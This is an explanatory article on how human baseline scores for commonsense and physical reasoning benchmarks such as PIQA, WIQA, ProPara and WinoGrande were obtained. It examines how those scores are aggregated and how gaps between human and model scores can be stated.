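# Human upper bounds on physical and commonsense reasoning benchmarks, and what the gaps to models show

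## What is a human upper bound, and what is it used for?

A human upper bound is a score that people obtained on a test for AI systems and that researchers treat as the highest a system should be expected to reach. It usually appears in the same table as the models' scores, and readers tend to treat the gap as a measure of what the models still lack. The human score matters more for tests of physical and commonsense reasoning, because these tests are based on the premise that people find the questions easy. A more neutral term is *human baseline*, which means the score people obtained under a particular protocol (who took the test, their instructions and time limits, and how their answers were combined), without the claim that no system should do better.

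### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, which lists the answers its makers count as correct (often called gold labels). Because the questions stay the same, anyone can compare a new system's score with older ones. *PIQA* (Physical Interaction: Question Answering; Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2020) contains roughly 21,000 questions about doing things with everyday objects. One question asks how to separate egg whites from the yolk using a water bottle. Option (a) is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and release, which creates suction and lifts the yolk. Option (b) is to press the bottle against the yolk and keep pushing, which supposedly has the same effect. Most people see at once that (b) can't work, since the bottle has to spring back before it can pull anything in.

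Physical commonsense is knowledge of how ordinary things behave when you handle them. Bisk and colleagues suspected that language models would have little of it, because people seldom write down obvious facts, such as that a toothpick is a bad tool for applying eyeshadow.

Exactly one option counts as correct, and accuracy is the percentage of questions on which the system or person chose it. The models of 2019 read the goal with each solution separately, scored each one, and chose the solution with the higher score. The chance level, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing, is 50% on two-option questions and 25% on four-option ones.

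Benchmark makers normally divide the questions into three sets. Developers may fine-tune a model, which means training it further, on the training questions and their answers. They use the validation set, also called the development set, to choose between versions of the model, and they don't use the test set until the end. PIQA has over 16,000 training questions, about 2,000 for validation and about 3,000 for testing. Bisk and colleagues tried many training settings for each model and reported whichever did best on the validation set, so the validation scores are probably slightly too high. RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook's AI laboratory and the strongest of the three they tried, got 79.2% on the validation questions and 77.1% on the test questions.

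Three other benchmarks from the same period have been used for years. *WIQA* (Tandon, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2019) presents a paragraph about a process such as beach erosion, and the task is to say whether a change, such as stormy weather, would increase erosion, decrease it or have no effect. *Tracking State Changes in Procedural Text* (Dalvi Mishra, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProPara, with questions about whether, when and where something such as sugar is created, destroyed or moved during a process such as photosynthesis. VCR (Visual Commonsense Reasoning), described in *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018), pairs a film still with a question about the people in it. The system must choose the right answer from four options, then the right reason from another four. Random guessing gets each step right 25% of the time and both right 6.25% of the time.

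### From several people's answers to one score

Several people usually answer each question, and researchers can combine their answers into a single figure in more than one way. One is single-person accuracy, the average of individuals' scores. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) defines it as the share of all individual responses that match the answer key. For *PsycheMME* (2026), a test of social understanding in videos, five people each answered the same 300 questions. Their individual scores ranged from 84.3% to 86.7%, and 1,279 of the 1,500 responses were correct, giving a single-person accuracy of 85.3%.

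Under a majority vote, researchers take the most common answer to each question and score it as one person's answer. Voting corrects many of the mistakes that people make independently. If three people each answer 90% of two-option questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. Voting doesn't correct mistakes that most people share. PIQA's human score of 94.9% comes from a majority vote among workers who had passed a qualifying test, so it reflects how well a small, screened group does more than how well one of its members would do alone. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) found that most of the human scores in SuperGLUE, a suite of ten language tests, came from majority votes, while one came from averaging individuals' scores.

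Agreement coefficients measure something else, namely how often people give the *same* answer, whether or not it is right, after an allowance for luck. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets out the common ones. Cohen's kappa, for two people, is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the share of questions on which they agreed and $P_e$ the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Two people who flip coins over two-option questions agree half the time. If two real people agree on 90%, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job by counting disagreements, $1 - D_o/D_e$ (observed over expected), and it copes with any number of people and with missing answers. The three people who supplied WIQA's human score reached an alpha of 0.908, where 1 is perfect agreement. A figure that high is good evidence that they understood the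 questions in the same way. They could still have agreed on a wrong answer.

### Solvable, comparable, unbeatable

Researchers put human scores to three uses, and the uses need different amounts of evidence.

Often a human baseline is included only to show that people can answer the questions. *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning from images, had thirty adults answer 60 questions each. The stated purpose was to check that the questions make sense to people, not to estimate ability in the wider population. *FactoryBench* (2026), which uses data from industrial machines, provides worked solutions that readers can check and rerun, and explicitly warns that this baseline does not measure human accuracy. The solutions are still enough to show that the questions can be answered from the information given, so a model's failure can't be blamed on an impossible question.

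For this purpose it is also reasonable to throw out questions that people fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) had four people solve each of 315 candidate questions and removed every question that fewer than three of them got right. Single-person accuracy was 80.3% on all the candidates and 90.8% on the 136 questions in the final set. The second number shows that the final questions are fair, but as a measure of how well people do at questions of this kind, it partly reflects the filtering.

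A human score can also serve as a reference for judging whether a model performs above or below people. For this use, it matters who the people were and what conditions they worked under. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) calls for a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. Few benchmarks come close to this. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, complain that the human sample is commonly whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online), so "human-level" means something different on each test. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, found that 52 of 101 reports introducing benchmarks of questions about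 images gave no human score.

The strongest use of a human upper bound is as a ceiling on model performance, but a paper can use the term without arguing for a ceiling. The results table for ProPara has a column headed "Human Upper Bound", with a figure of about 80%. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues conclude from it that the task is feasible and well defined, and that there is plenty of room for better models. This doesn't imply that a system couldn't reach 85%.

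### Why people can be beaten

The idea of an upper bound has a history in computational linguistics. *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs* (Gale, Church and Yarowsky, 1992) examined programs that decide which sense of an ambiguous word a writer meant, such as whether "crane" refers to a bird or a machine. It estimated the upper bound from how often human judges agreed, on the assumption that a program's performance can't be measured more precisely than people can agree on the right answer.

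Such a bound depends heavily on the task. In an experiment by Julia Jorgensen, nine people sorted sentences by the sense of a word, and their agreement was 68%. Gale and colleagues estimated that a program that ignores context and always picks a word's most common sense would score about 75% on ambiguous words, higher than this supposed upper bound. When they used an easier task, deciding whether two lines of text used a word in the same sense, agreement among five judges rose to 96.8%.

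In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen looked for the source of the belief that agreement between people limits how well a machine can score. They found several papers that asserted this limit, but none that established it or cited a source that did. They also found 20 systems, in six papers, that had scored above the human agreement figure.

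A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two people each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A program that is always right agrees with each of them 90% of the time. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) ran a large set of simulations and found that a model can beat human agreement, especially when the people are noisy and classify things differently, provided the model's form suits the problem.

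Human accuracy against an answer key isn't a maximum either, because the people tested are seldom the best available. Researchers who train programs to play Atari video games commonly report scores on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a fixed human baseline. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) puts the human world records on that scale, and the median record is about 4,400%. A program at 200% counted as "superhuman" but was still far below the best humans.

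Test conditions can also lower human scores. Kang and colleagues had people answer 960 questions about images under four viewing conditions. Even under the most favourable one, each of the 20 models they tested correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong. Many of those questions depended on small details in large images, which people may be unable to make out on a fixed-size screen. Kang and colleagues call their human score "a standardized reference, not a human ceiling".

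Bisk and colleagues thought it entirely reasonable that systems trained on large amounts of web text would one day pass the human score on PIQA, and they never claimed that score was a ceiling. They noticed that some of the models' apparent mistakes were correct answers that took a web search to verify. By 2023, the best systems already scored higher than people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, according to Declerck and colleagues, who attributed much of that to how the comparison was set up.

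### Three ways to state the gap

Write *H* for the human score, *M* for the model's score and *C* for the chance level, all in percent. Then

$$\text{raw gap} = H - M$$

$$\text{ratio of error rates} = \frac{100 - M}{100 - H}$$

$$\text{chance-adjusted score} = \frac{M - C}{H - C}$$

On PIQA in 2019, human accuracy (*H*) was 94.9%, RoBERTa's accuracy (*M*) was 79.2% and chance (*C*) was 50%. The raw gap was 15.7 percentage points. RoBERTa got 20.8% of the questions wrong, about four times the human error rate of 5.1%. It scored 29.2 points above chance, which is 65% of the 44.9-point difference between chance and human accuracy.

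These comparisons all use validation scores, because people answered only the validation questions. Bisk and colleagues report a gap of roughly 18 points, presumably because they compared RoBERTa's test score of 77.1% with the human validation score. Mixing the two sets can add a couple of points to the gap without any change in the model.

The chance-adjusted score has the same form as the Atari score above. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) gives the usual reading, in which 0 is random play, 1 is human level, a score above 1 suggests superhuman ability, and a negative score is worse than random. *MuseBench* (2026), a test on audiovisual art, uses a variant in which the top of the scale is a perfect score instead of the human score. On that scale, RoBERTa's 2019 result would be 58% and the human score 90%. Some adjustment of this kind is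 necessary whenever questions differ in the number of options. Kang and colleagues, who drew on ten benchmarks with chance levels from 20% to 50%, avoided the problem by reducing every question to two options.

The choice of measure changes which benchmark looks hardest. Here are the best models from the original papers on PIQA, WIQA and the answer step of VCR, all from 2018 and 2019. BERT is a Google language model, and R2C is a system VCR's creators built for the task.

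| Benchmark and model | Human | Model | Chance | Raw gap (points) | Ratio of error rates | Chance-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA, RoBERTa | 94.9 | 79.2 | 50 | 15.7 | 4.1 | 65% |
| WIQA, BERT | 96.3 | 73.8 | 33.3 | 22.5 | 7.1 | 64% |
| VCR (answer), R2C | 91.0 | 65.1 | 25 | 25.9 | 3.9 | 61% |

The raw gap between human and model accuracy is largest on VCR and smallest on PIQA. The ratio of error rates is about the same on those two benchmarks, while WIQA stands out. After adjusting for chance, all three models had covered nearly the same share of the distance from chance to human accuracy, so much of the difference in raw gaps comes from the number of answer options per question.

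The ratio of error rates is also the most fragile of the three, because it divides by a small number. WIQA's human score comes from only 100 questions. If people had made twice as many mistakes, the raw gap would shrink from 22.5 to 18.9 points, but the ratio would fall by half, from 7.1 to 3.6. Where people score 100%, as they did on two of the SuperGLUE tasks, the ratio is undefined.

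## How was the human score for PIQA and similar text tests obtained?

Crowdworkers wrote and checked PIQA's questions, which largely determined how easy the questions would be for people. A screened group of crowdworkers then answered questions from the validation set, and Bisk and colleagues combined their answers into a human score of 94.9%.

### Writing and checking the questions

Bisk and colleagues first asked workers to name a task and a tool, without any other prompt. Most people thought of the kitchen or the garage (forks, knives, hammers, drills) and rarely of the hundreds of other things in their homes, such as shower curtains or sidewalk chalk. So the researchers gave each worker a link to a page on instructables.com, where users post instructions for anything from cooking to car repair. The worker glanced at the page for inspiration and invented two small tasks. For each task,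 the worker wrote a goal, a solution that works, and a "trick", which is a similar solution that doesn't work. One goal is to make an outdoor pillow. The solution is to blow into a trash bag and tie it with a rubber band, and the trick is to blow into a tin can instead.

The instructions asked for subtle tricks and warned against obvious ones, such as swapping cooking oil for motor oil. In roughly 60% of the questions the two options differ by only one or two words, and an option averages 21 words, so a hurried reader can easily miss the difference. The workers' interface therefore had a button that highlighted the differences. Bisk and colleagues found that it made workers substantially faster and more accurate. They don't mention whether the people who scored 94.9% also had the button, which would have given them some help that the models lacked.

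Workers had to pass a qualifying task before they could write questions. They had to tell well-formed pairs of goals and solutions from overly vague ones with more than 80% accuracy. Other workers then checked the questions in batches of several thousand. Bisk and colleagues dropped workers who often disagreed with the rest, as well as questions on which the checkers disagreed. Some of those questions had correct answers but required specialist knowledge, such as woodworking terms, which the researchers didn't count as common sense.

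Removing questions that people tend to disagree on is reasonable for a test of common sense, but it also raises the human score. The last step, adversarial filtering, made the test harder for models by automatically removing questions that a chosen model (here BERT) could answer too easily.

Some questions with two workable answers remained after all of this. One asks how to make sure that all the clocks in a house are accurate. One option is to have somebody stand at a solar clock in the garden and shout the time to somebody indoors, who corrects each clock. The other is to replace the wind-up clocks with digital ones. Bisk and colleagues acknowledge that both answers may be technically correct in such cases, and the answer key marks the more convenient one as correct.

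### The vote behind 94.9%

Bisk and colleagues describe the human test in a two-sentence footnote. They took a majority vote of workers who had scored at least 90% on the qualifying task. They do not say how many people voted on each question or how many questions people answered.

According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "Physical Interaction: Question Answering"*, a description on a site that hosts datasets, PIQA's validation set has exactly 1,838 questions. People may well have answered all of them, since 1,744 correct answers out of 1,838 rounds to the human score of 94.9%. A sample of 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 questions couldn't have produced that score, because no whole number of correct answers rounds to it. If people did answer all 1,838, the margin of error from the choice of questions is only about one point either way.

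The unreported number of voters is a bigger problem. If people make mistakes independently, a majority vote of three reaches 94.9% when each person scores about 86%, and a vote of five reaches it when each scores about 81%. Real mistakes overlap, so the individual scores were probably higher than that, but the published figure isn't enough to work out how well a single person does on PIQA. The closest evidence comes from informal checks in *Global PIQA* (2025), a later test with different questions in more than 100 languages, where individual annotators averaged 95.1%.

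To qualify, workers had to score 90% on a task that tested whether they could spot a badly specified goal or solution. The task therefore selected for careful reading rather than knowledge of household objects, and careful reading helps a lot when the options differ by a single word. The footnote doesn't state how many workers qualified, or whether any of them had earlier written or checked the questions they voted on.

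Some of the 5.1% of answers that people got wrong may have been correct. Next to their account of the human vote, Bisk and colleagues remark that some "mistakes" proved right after a web search, which could refer to people's errors as well as the models'. If it does, the answer key marked some good human answers as wrong, and 94.9% is slightly too low. The 5.1% is only 94 of 1,838 questions, so 18 faulty ones among them would shift the score by about a point. Bisk and colleagues thought that models might one day pass the human score, but they weren't much interested in that outcome. They wrote that matching people by finding a lot of similar text and fine-tuning heavily on it would be "very much *not the point*", since they wanted systems that learn about the world by interacting with it.

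### "95% against 77%"

People answered validation questions because the test questions were unavailable. The filtering program automatically split the questions into training, validation and test sets. The test answers then went onto a leaderboard that was hidden even from the researchers and accepted one submission a week.

In the preprint's abstract, Bisk and colleagues compare 95% for people with about 77% for models, but the human score comes from the validation questions and the model score is RoBERTa's on the test questions. The abstract of the version published at the AAAI conference in 2020 gives about 75% for models, although RoBERTa's scores in the results table are the same. Readers of the abstracts could conclude that the gap is 18 or 20 points, when it is 15.7 on the validation questions.

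All three models scored lower on the test set than on the validation set, by 0.3 points for BERT, 1.7 for GPT (an early OpenAI model) and 2.1 for RoBERTa. Tuning on the validation questions probably explains part of the drop. If the test questions were also slightly harder, people would have scored lower on them too, and the comparison with 77% makes the gap look too large. The size of that effect is unknown because no human score exists for the test set. Hugging Face's description also mentions a second leaderboard with a different hidden set of 3,446 questions, which the 94.9% doesn't cover either.

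### Five other text tests

Several other commonsense tests from the same period have the same kind of human score. The table shows how researchers obtained each one. All six scores are majority votes.

| Test | Options | Who answered | Questions answered | Human score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 2 | Workers with at least 90% on a qualifying task; number unstated | Validation set; number unstated | 94.9 |
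| SWAG | 4 | 5 crowdworkers | 100 | 88 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 5 crowdworkers | 400, weighted by source | 95.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 5 crowdworkers per question, no qualifying task | 100 | 88.9 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 2 | Players of the game that produced the questions; number unstated | Development set; number unstated | 94.1 |
| WinoGrande | 2 | 3 crowdworkers per question | Apparently all 1,767 test questions | 94.0 |

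Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, took captions from videos and asked what happens next. In one example, a woman sits down at a piano on stage, and the correct ending is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. One of the wrong endings, in which she smiles with someone as the music plays, isn't absurd. The correct answer is the video's actual next caption, so people have to guess which ending happened, even when others are possible.

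SWAG is unusually informative because Zellers and colleagues reported the human score at several group sizes. One worker scored 82.8%, a vote of three reached 85% and a vote of five reached 88%. The first author, whom they list as the expert, scored 85.0%. Because the vote of five beat the expert, they concluded that the true upper bound was probably higher still. This is thin evidence, since the vote got only three more of the 100 questions right than the expert did. The workers' mistakes must also have overlapped, with most of the workers getting a fair number of the same questions wrong. If each worker had been right 82.8% of the time independently of the others, a vote of five would have reached at least 96%.

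After BERT nearly matched the human score on SWAG, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built a harder successor, *HellaSwag*. It mixes video captions with passages from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles. At first, people picked the true ending for only 60% of the caption questions, against 93.5% for WikiHow. The researchers then ran several rounds of checking in which they replaced machine-written endings that workers found realistic, and they kept only the questions on which workers were most likely to choose the true ending. Human accuracy on the captions rose to 94%. This process made the questions easier for people, so the overall human score of 95.6% partly reflects how thoroughly the researchers removed the questions people failed.

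The human score for HellaSwag comes from 200 caption questions and 200 WikiHow questions, with five workers voting on each. They scored 94.0% on captions and 96.5% on WikiHow. Zellers and colleagues report ten human scores for different parts of the benchmark, but only these two were measured. The rest are averages of the two, weighted by how many questions of each type a part contains. The test set has about 3,500 caption questions and 6,500 WikiHow questions, which gives 95.6%. The validation set has slightly more from WikiHow, which gives 95.7%. The benchmark also separates questions on topics that appear in the training set from questions on topics that don't, and BERT scored about five points lower on the unfamiliar topics. The human scores for these two parts are nearly identical, but this isn't evidence that people handle unfamiliar topics equally well, because the calculation doesn't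 take topic into account.

*HellaSwag* describes workers choosing among four endings, as the models do, in its main text, but among five in an appendix. With five, workers would score 20% by guessing instead of 25%. *HellaSwag-Pro* (2025), a later remake in Chinese and English, averages the accuracy of three workers on 400 questions instead of taking a vote, so its human score isn't directly comparable with the original's.

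The least screened group answered CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions that crowd workers wrote from a database of related concepts. In *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2019) drew 100 questions at random and had five workers answer each one, none of whom had helped write the questions. They set no qualifying task and didn't require "master" status, which Mechanical Turk gives to workers with a strong record. The score was 88.9%, which is lower than PIQA's and closer to how an ordinary person would do.

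The group may not be the whole reason. Two workers checked each CommonsenseQA question, and it stayed in if at least one of them chose the intended answer. Some odd questions got through. In one, about where you may be if you're buying pork chops at a corner shop, "iowa" is marked correct and "town" is marked wrong. The 88.9% score is also puzzling, because a vote on exactly 100 questions should produce a whole number. Getting 88 out of 99 right would give 88.9%, so perhaps one question dropped out, or the researchers split the credit for tied votes. Either way, with so few questions, the margin of error is about six points in each direction.

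For *CommonsenseQA 2.0*, workers played a game in which they earned points for writing yes-or-no questions that an AI model answered wrongly, such as whether a playing card can cut soft cheese. Other players then judged whether the answer to each was yes or no. Talmor, Yoran and colleagues (2022) labelled 2,753 questions by hand and trained a simple statistical model on them to combine the players' judgments into a final answer. The model gave more weight to players with a good record. The researchers kept 14,343 of the 144,682 questions players wrote.

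To get the human score, Talmor and colleagues gave players a batch of questions they hadn't seen before. Individual accuracy averaged 90.3%, and the majority vote matched the answer key on 94.1% of questions. The key came from the judgments of other players in the same game, so the score partly measures agreement between two groups of players. The key also contained some errors. When the researchers tested their statistical model on hand-labelled questions, 92% of those that passed its filter had the right label. If that rate held for the final benchmark, which went through some further checks, a person who answered every question correctly would score about 92%, below the published human score. Like PIQA's human score, the 94.1% comes from the development set, but the abstract compares it with a model's test score of 70.2%. The mismatch hardly matters here, since the same model scored 69.9%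 on the development set.

*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) has the best-matched comparison of the six. Each question is a sentence with a blank and two candidates to fill it. In one, Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, and the task is to decide which of them had less time to get ready for school. Three workers checked every question that others had written. A question survived if most of the three answered it correctly, if they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible, and if nearby words alone didn't give the answer away. About a third of the questions failed.

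Sakaguchi and colleagues then computed the human score as a majority vote of three workers "for each question", which suggests that people answered all 1,267 development questions and all 1,767 test questions. They scored 94.1% on the development set and 94.0% on the test set, so people and models can be compared on the same test questions. The votes must have been new, because a majority had already answered every surviving question correctly, and reusing those earlier votes would have produced a score of 100%. The new majorities therefore missed about 6% of the questions that earlier majorities had answered correctly.

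Sakaguchi and colleagues also tested their workers on the Winograd Schema Challenge, the older test that WinoGrande imitates. Experts wrote its 273 problems by hand. The workers scored 96.5%, 4.4 points above the human score of 92.1% that Bender had published in 2015. The best model in the paper scored 90.1%, which is 2 points below Bender's human score and 6.4 below the workers' score.

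## How were the human scores for WIQA and ProPara obtained?

ProPara's human score comes from how closely crowdworkers agreed with each other while they labelled the data. The human score for WIQA, which reuses ProPara's paragraphs, is probably the average of three people's individual scores. Neither seems to be a majority vote like the six scores in the table above.

### ProPara's grids

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, wrote ProPara's paragraphs in answer to prompts such as "What happens during photosynthesis?" Dalvi Mishra and colleagues dropped texts of four sentences or fewer, which left 488 paragraphs about 183 processes. They turned each paragraph into a grid whose columns are the things that the process creates, destroys or moves, and whose rows record where each thing is after each sentence. In this simplified grid for photosynthesis, a dash means that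 the thing doesn't exist and a question mark means that its location is unknown.

| Moment | Water | Light | CO2 | Mixture | Sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the process | soil | sun | ? | – | – |
| 1. Roots absorb water | roots | sun | ? | – | – |
| 2. Water flows to the leaf | leaf | sun | ? | – | – |
| 3. Light and CO2 enter the leaf | leaf | leaf | leaf | – | – |
| 4. All three combine into a mixture | – | – | – | leaf | – |
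| 5. The mixture forms sugar | – | – | – | – | leaf |

The test questions ask *whether* a thing is created, destroyed or moved, *when* this happens and *where*. Sugar, for example, is created at step 5 in the leaf. The place where sugar forms is not in the text, so the reader has to infer it from the location of the ingredients. The "when" and "where" questions cover only things that are created, destroyed or moved.

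"When" questions can have several right answers, since water moves at both step 1 and step 2. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues therefore score them with F1, which combines precision (*P*, the share of the given answers that are in the answer key) and recall (*R*, the share of the key's answers that were given):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A "where" answer is correct if it matches the location in the key or is a part of it, ignoring small words such as "the" and differences in word endings.

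In-house experts, all with at least a college degree, first chose the things to track, which formed the columns of each grid, and marked the steps at which each was created or destroyed. A second expert checked their work. Mechanical Turk workers then filled in the locations, using either a phrase from the paragraph or "unknown". Five workers each completed a separate grid for every paragraph. The average agreement between two workers was 0.67, though it isn't clear whether that figure is corrected for chance. Gupta and Durrett (2019), in *Tracking Discrete and Continuous Entity State for Process Understanding*, describe the same split between experts and crowd workers and give an average of 6.7 sentences and 4.17 tracked things per paragraph.

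### The best of five workers

To get the human upper bound, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues compared each worker's grid with the other workers' grids for the same paragraph and kept the score of the worker who matched the others best. The strongest model in the paper was ProGlobal, a neural network they built for the task.

| Question | Number in test set | Human upper bound (%) | ProGlobal (%) | Gap (points) |
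|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it created, destroyed or moved? | 750 | 91.67 | 62.95 | 28.7 |
| When? | 601 | 87.66 | 36.39 | 51.3 |
| Where? | 823 | 62.96 | 35.90 | 27.1 |
| All questions | 2,174 | 79.69 | 45.37 | 34.3 |

Unlike a majority vote, this method doesn't pool the workers' answers, so each worker's mistakes lower that worker's score. Each worker is also graded against the other workers' answers, which may be wrong, so a worker who is right when the rest are wrong loses marks.

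Picking the best worker afterwards has the opposite effect, raising the score. If the five scores on a paragraph varied independently with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best would be about 12 points above the average. There isn't enough information to say which effect is larger. The best worker may also have differed between paragraphs, so 79.69% probably isn't any one person's score.

Experts had also done a large part of the task for the workers by marking what was created or destroyed and when. All five workers received the same marks, so they could disagree only about locations, and therefore about movements. The 750 "is" questions presumably ask whether each of 250 things is created, whether it is destroyed and whether it moves. If the five grids matched perfectly on creation and destruction, the best worker's overall score of 91.67% means that this worker matched the others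 on only about 75% of the movement questions.

ProGlobal had to infer creation and destruction from the text. When Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined 100 of its errors, 37 came from a creation or destruction that the text left implicit. In one paragraph, for example, fuel goes into a generator, which converts mechanical energy into electrical energy, and the reader has to infer that the fuel is used up. People had the experts' marks to help them, which explains part of the 34-point gap. The marks probably matter most for the "when" questions, where the gap is largest.

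### Why people score only 63% on "where"

The low human score on "where" questions is probably due to the scoring rule at least as much as to people's understanding. Workers chose answers from the words of the paragraph, which often contains several reasonable ones. For example, a fuller version of the photosynthesis text begins with chloroplasts in the leaf of the plant trapping light, so "chloroplasts", "leaf" and "plant" all fairly describe where the light ends up. Under the rule, "leaf" is correct when the key has "leaf of the plant", but "leaf of the plant" is wrong when the key has "leaf", and "chloroplasts" is wrong in both cases.

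In 17 of ProGlobal's 100 errors, the location was simply wrong. In six, the phrase was too long, and in four, it was at a different level of detail, such as a whole object instead of one of its parts. Wording probably accounts for a larger share of people's mismatches, since people seldom get the location completely wrong, but the researchers didn't analyze people's errors this way.

Without the "where" questions, the human upper bound on ProPara would be about 90% instead of 79.69%. A model that always named a sensible place would lose marks on them as people do. However, a model trained on ProPara can learn which phrases its workers tend to choose, so it may score above the human 63% on these questions.

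Some of the missing 37 points may be real mistakes. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, avoided the wording problem by generating their stories with a program. In each story somebody tidies a room and moves objects between places such as a box, a bag and a drawer, so there is one right answer, a single word. They recruited 48 people through Prolific, a site for online studies, and gave them 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer.

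Individual accuracy was 75.3% when people typed the location and 79.3% when they chose between two options. Each average leaves out anyone who scored below 50% on that task, which raises it somewhat. People who typed their answers were right 87.2% of the time with one object in one place, but only 65.0% of the time when they had to follow three objects. Two language models with about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had nearly perfect scores at every difficulty level. ProPara's workers were labelling paragraphs, not answering against a clock, so they probably made real mistakes less often than these participants.

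### A second ProPara score with no human baseline

A few months after ProPara appeared, the same group introduced a different way of scoring it. Tandon, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Actions and State Changes by Injecting Commonsense Knowledge*, ask four questions about each whole process:

- What are its inputs?
- What are its outputs?
- What is converted into what, when and where?
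- What moves, when, from where and to where?

An answer about a conversion or a movement has four parts and gets partial credit if some of them are right. The final score is the average of the four F1 scores. The same ProGlobal model scores 49.4 on this scale and 45.37 on the original one. The new system, ProStruct, scores 53.7.

There is no human score for this version. The figures 79.69 and 53.7 come from different questions and marking rules, so the 26-point difference between them is not meaningful.

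### WIQA's influence graphs

To produce WIQA's questions about changes to a process, crowdworkers built influence graphs, which are diagrams of changes joined by arrows. A plus sign on an arrow means that one change causes or increases the next, and a minus sign means that it prevents or reduces the next. For example, storms strengthen the wind, which makes the waves bigger, which speeds up beach erosion. Workers answered five questions, such as which change would have which intermediate effect, and their answers filled in a fixed template.

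A program then turned paths through the 2,107 graphs into questions with three options: "correct" if the stated effect would happen, "opposite" if the reverse would happen, and "no effect" if neither would happen.

| Change | Does it result in more erosion? |
|---|---|
| The waves are bigger | Correct |
| There are storms | Correct |
| The wind isn't blowing | Opposite |
| There are more wildfires | No effect |

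The program gets the answer by multiplying the signs along the path, so two minus signs make a plus. For "no effect" questions, it takes a change, like the wildfires, from an unrelated paragraph. Occasionally the borrowed change does have an effect, which makes the answer wrong.

Tandon and colleagues therefore had five crowdworkers answer each candidate test question and kept the 88% on which at least three agreed. With three options this rule is fairly lenient, since it removes only questions on which the workers split two, two and one. Five people guessing at random would pass it 63% of the time. Tandon and colleagues also say that the test set no longer contains questions wrongly marked "no effect", which suggests that the majority also had to match the answer from the graph, though they don't say this explicitly. As with PIQA, this filtering raises the human score.

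### The three people behind 96.33%

Three people then answered the same 100 questions, which Tandon and colleagues had drawn at random from the WIQA test set, and scored 96.33%. Like BERT, which scored 73.80%, they were given the paragraphs along with the questions.

The score is almost certainly the average of the three individual scores, because it equals 289 correct answers out of 300 (96.3%), and a majority vote on 100 questions would have given a whole-number percentage. A vote would probably have scored slightly higher, at about 98%. The reported alpha of 0.908 implies that the three people disagreed on about nine questions, and since they gave 11 wrong answers in total, the majority was probably wrong on only about two. The difference is small, and with only 100 questions the score is uncertain by a few points anyway.

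Tandon and colleagues don't say who the three people were, but they were probably more careful or better prepared than typical crowdworkers. The five workers who filtered the questions had an alpha of only 0.6, which means any two of them gave the same answer about 73% of the time if the three possible answers were about equally common. Removing the 12% of questions that split the workers would raise this to about 81%. The three people agreed about 94% of the time, so filtering explains less than half of the difference between the two groups. An ordinary crowdworker might score lower than 96.33% on the same questions.

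### The gap on effects from outside the paragraph

BERT got 89.38% on "no effect" questions, 79.68% on questions about changes to things mentioned in the paragraph, and only 56.13% on questions about changes from outside the paragraph, such as the storms. The last type needs the most common sense, and Tandon and colleagues conclude that the model is "37 points behind human performance" on it.

The WIQA paper reports no human score for individual question types, so the comparison has to use the overall score of 96.33%. Subtracting 56.13 from that gives a gap of 40.2 points, not 37. A gap of 37 would fit a human score of about 93% on these questions, which the paper doesn't report.

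The missing figure doesn't matter much for the conclusion that BERT was far behind people. If the sample of 100 questions had the same mix as the full test set, about 40 of them were about outside changes, which gives about 120 human answers. People would have scored about 91% on these questions if all 11 human mistakes fell on them, and 100% if none did. The gap to BERT would then be between 35 and 44 points.

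### Scores for explanations

A model can choose "opposite" without being able to explain the choice, so researchers have also tried to score explanations. None of the explanation tests described here has a measured human accuracy, although one includes a set of scores labelled "human".

WIQA's graphs contain reasons for the answers, and Tandon and colleagues collected these into a database. Each explanation is a short chain that starts with the change, passes through one or two sentences from the paragraph, each marked "more" or "less", and ends with the effect. For example, if a person's ears are less protected, *more* sound enters the ear, *more* sound hits the eardrum, and the person detects more sound. "No effect" questions have no explanation because no path connects the change to the effect.

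*What-if I ask you to explain* (Rajagopal, Tandon et al., 2020) introduced QUARTET, the first system to produce these chains. QUARTET chooses the two sentences, the direction of the change in them, and the final answer. Its explanation accuracy is the average of its accuracy on those four choices.

| Choice | QUARTET | "Human" |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 69.2 | 75.9 |
| Second sentence | 66.0 | 66.1 |
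| Direction | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| Final answer | 82.1 | 96.3 |
| Average of the four | 73.3 | 81.6 |

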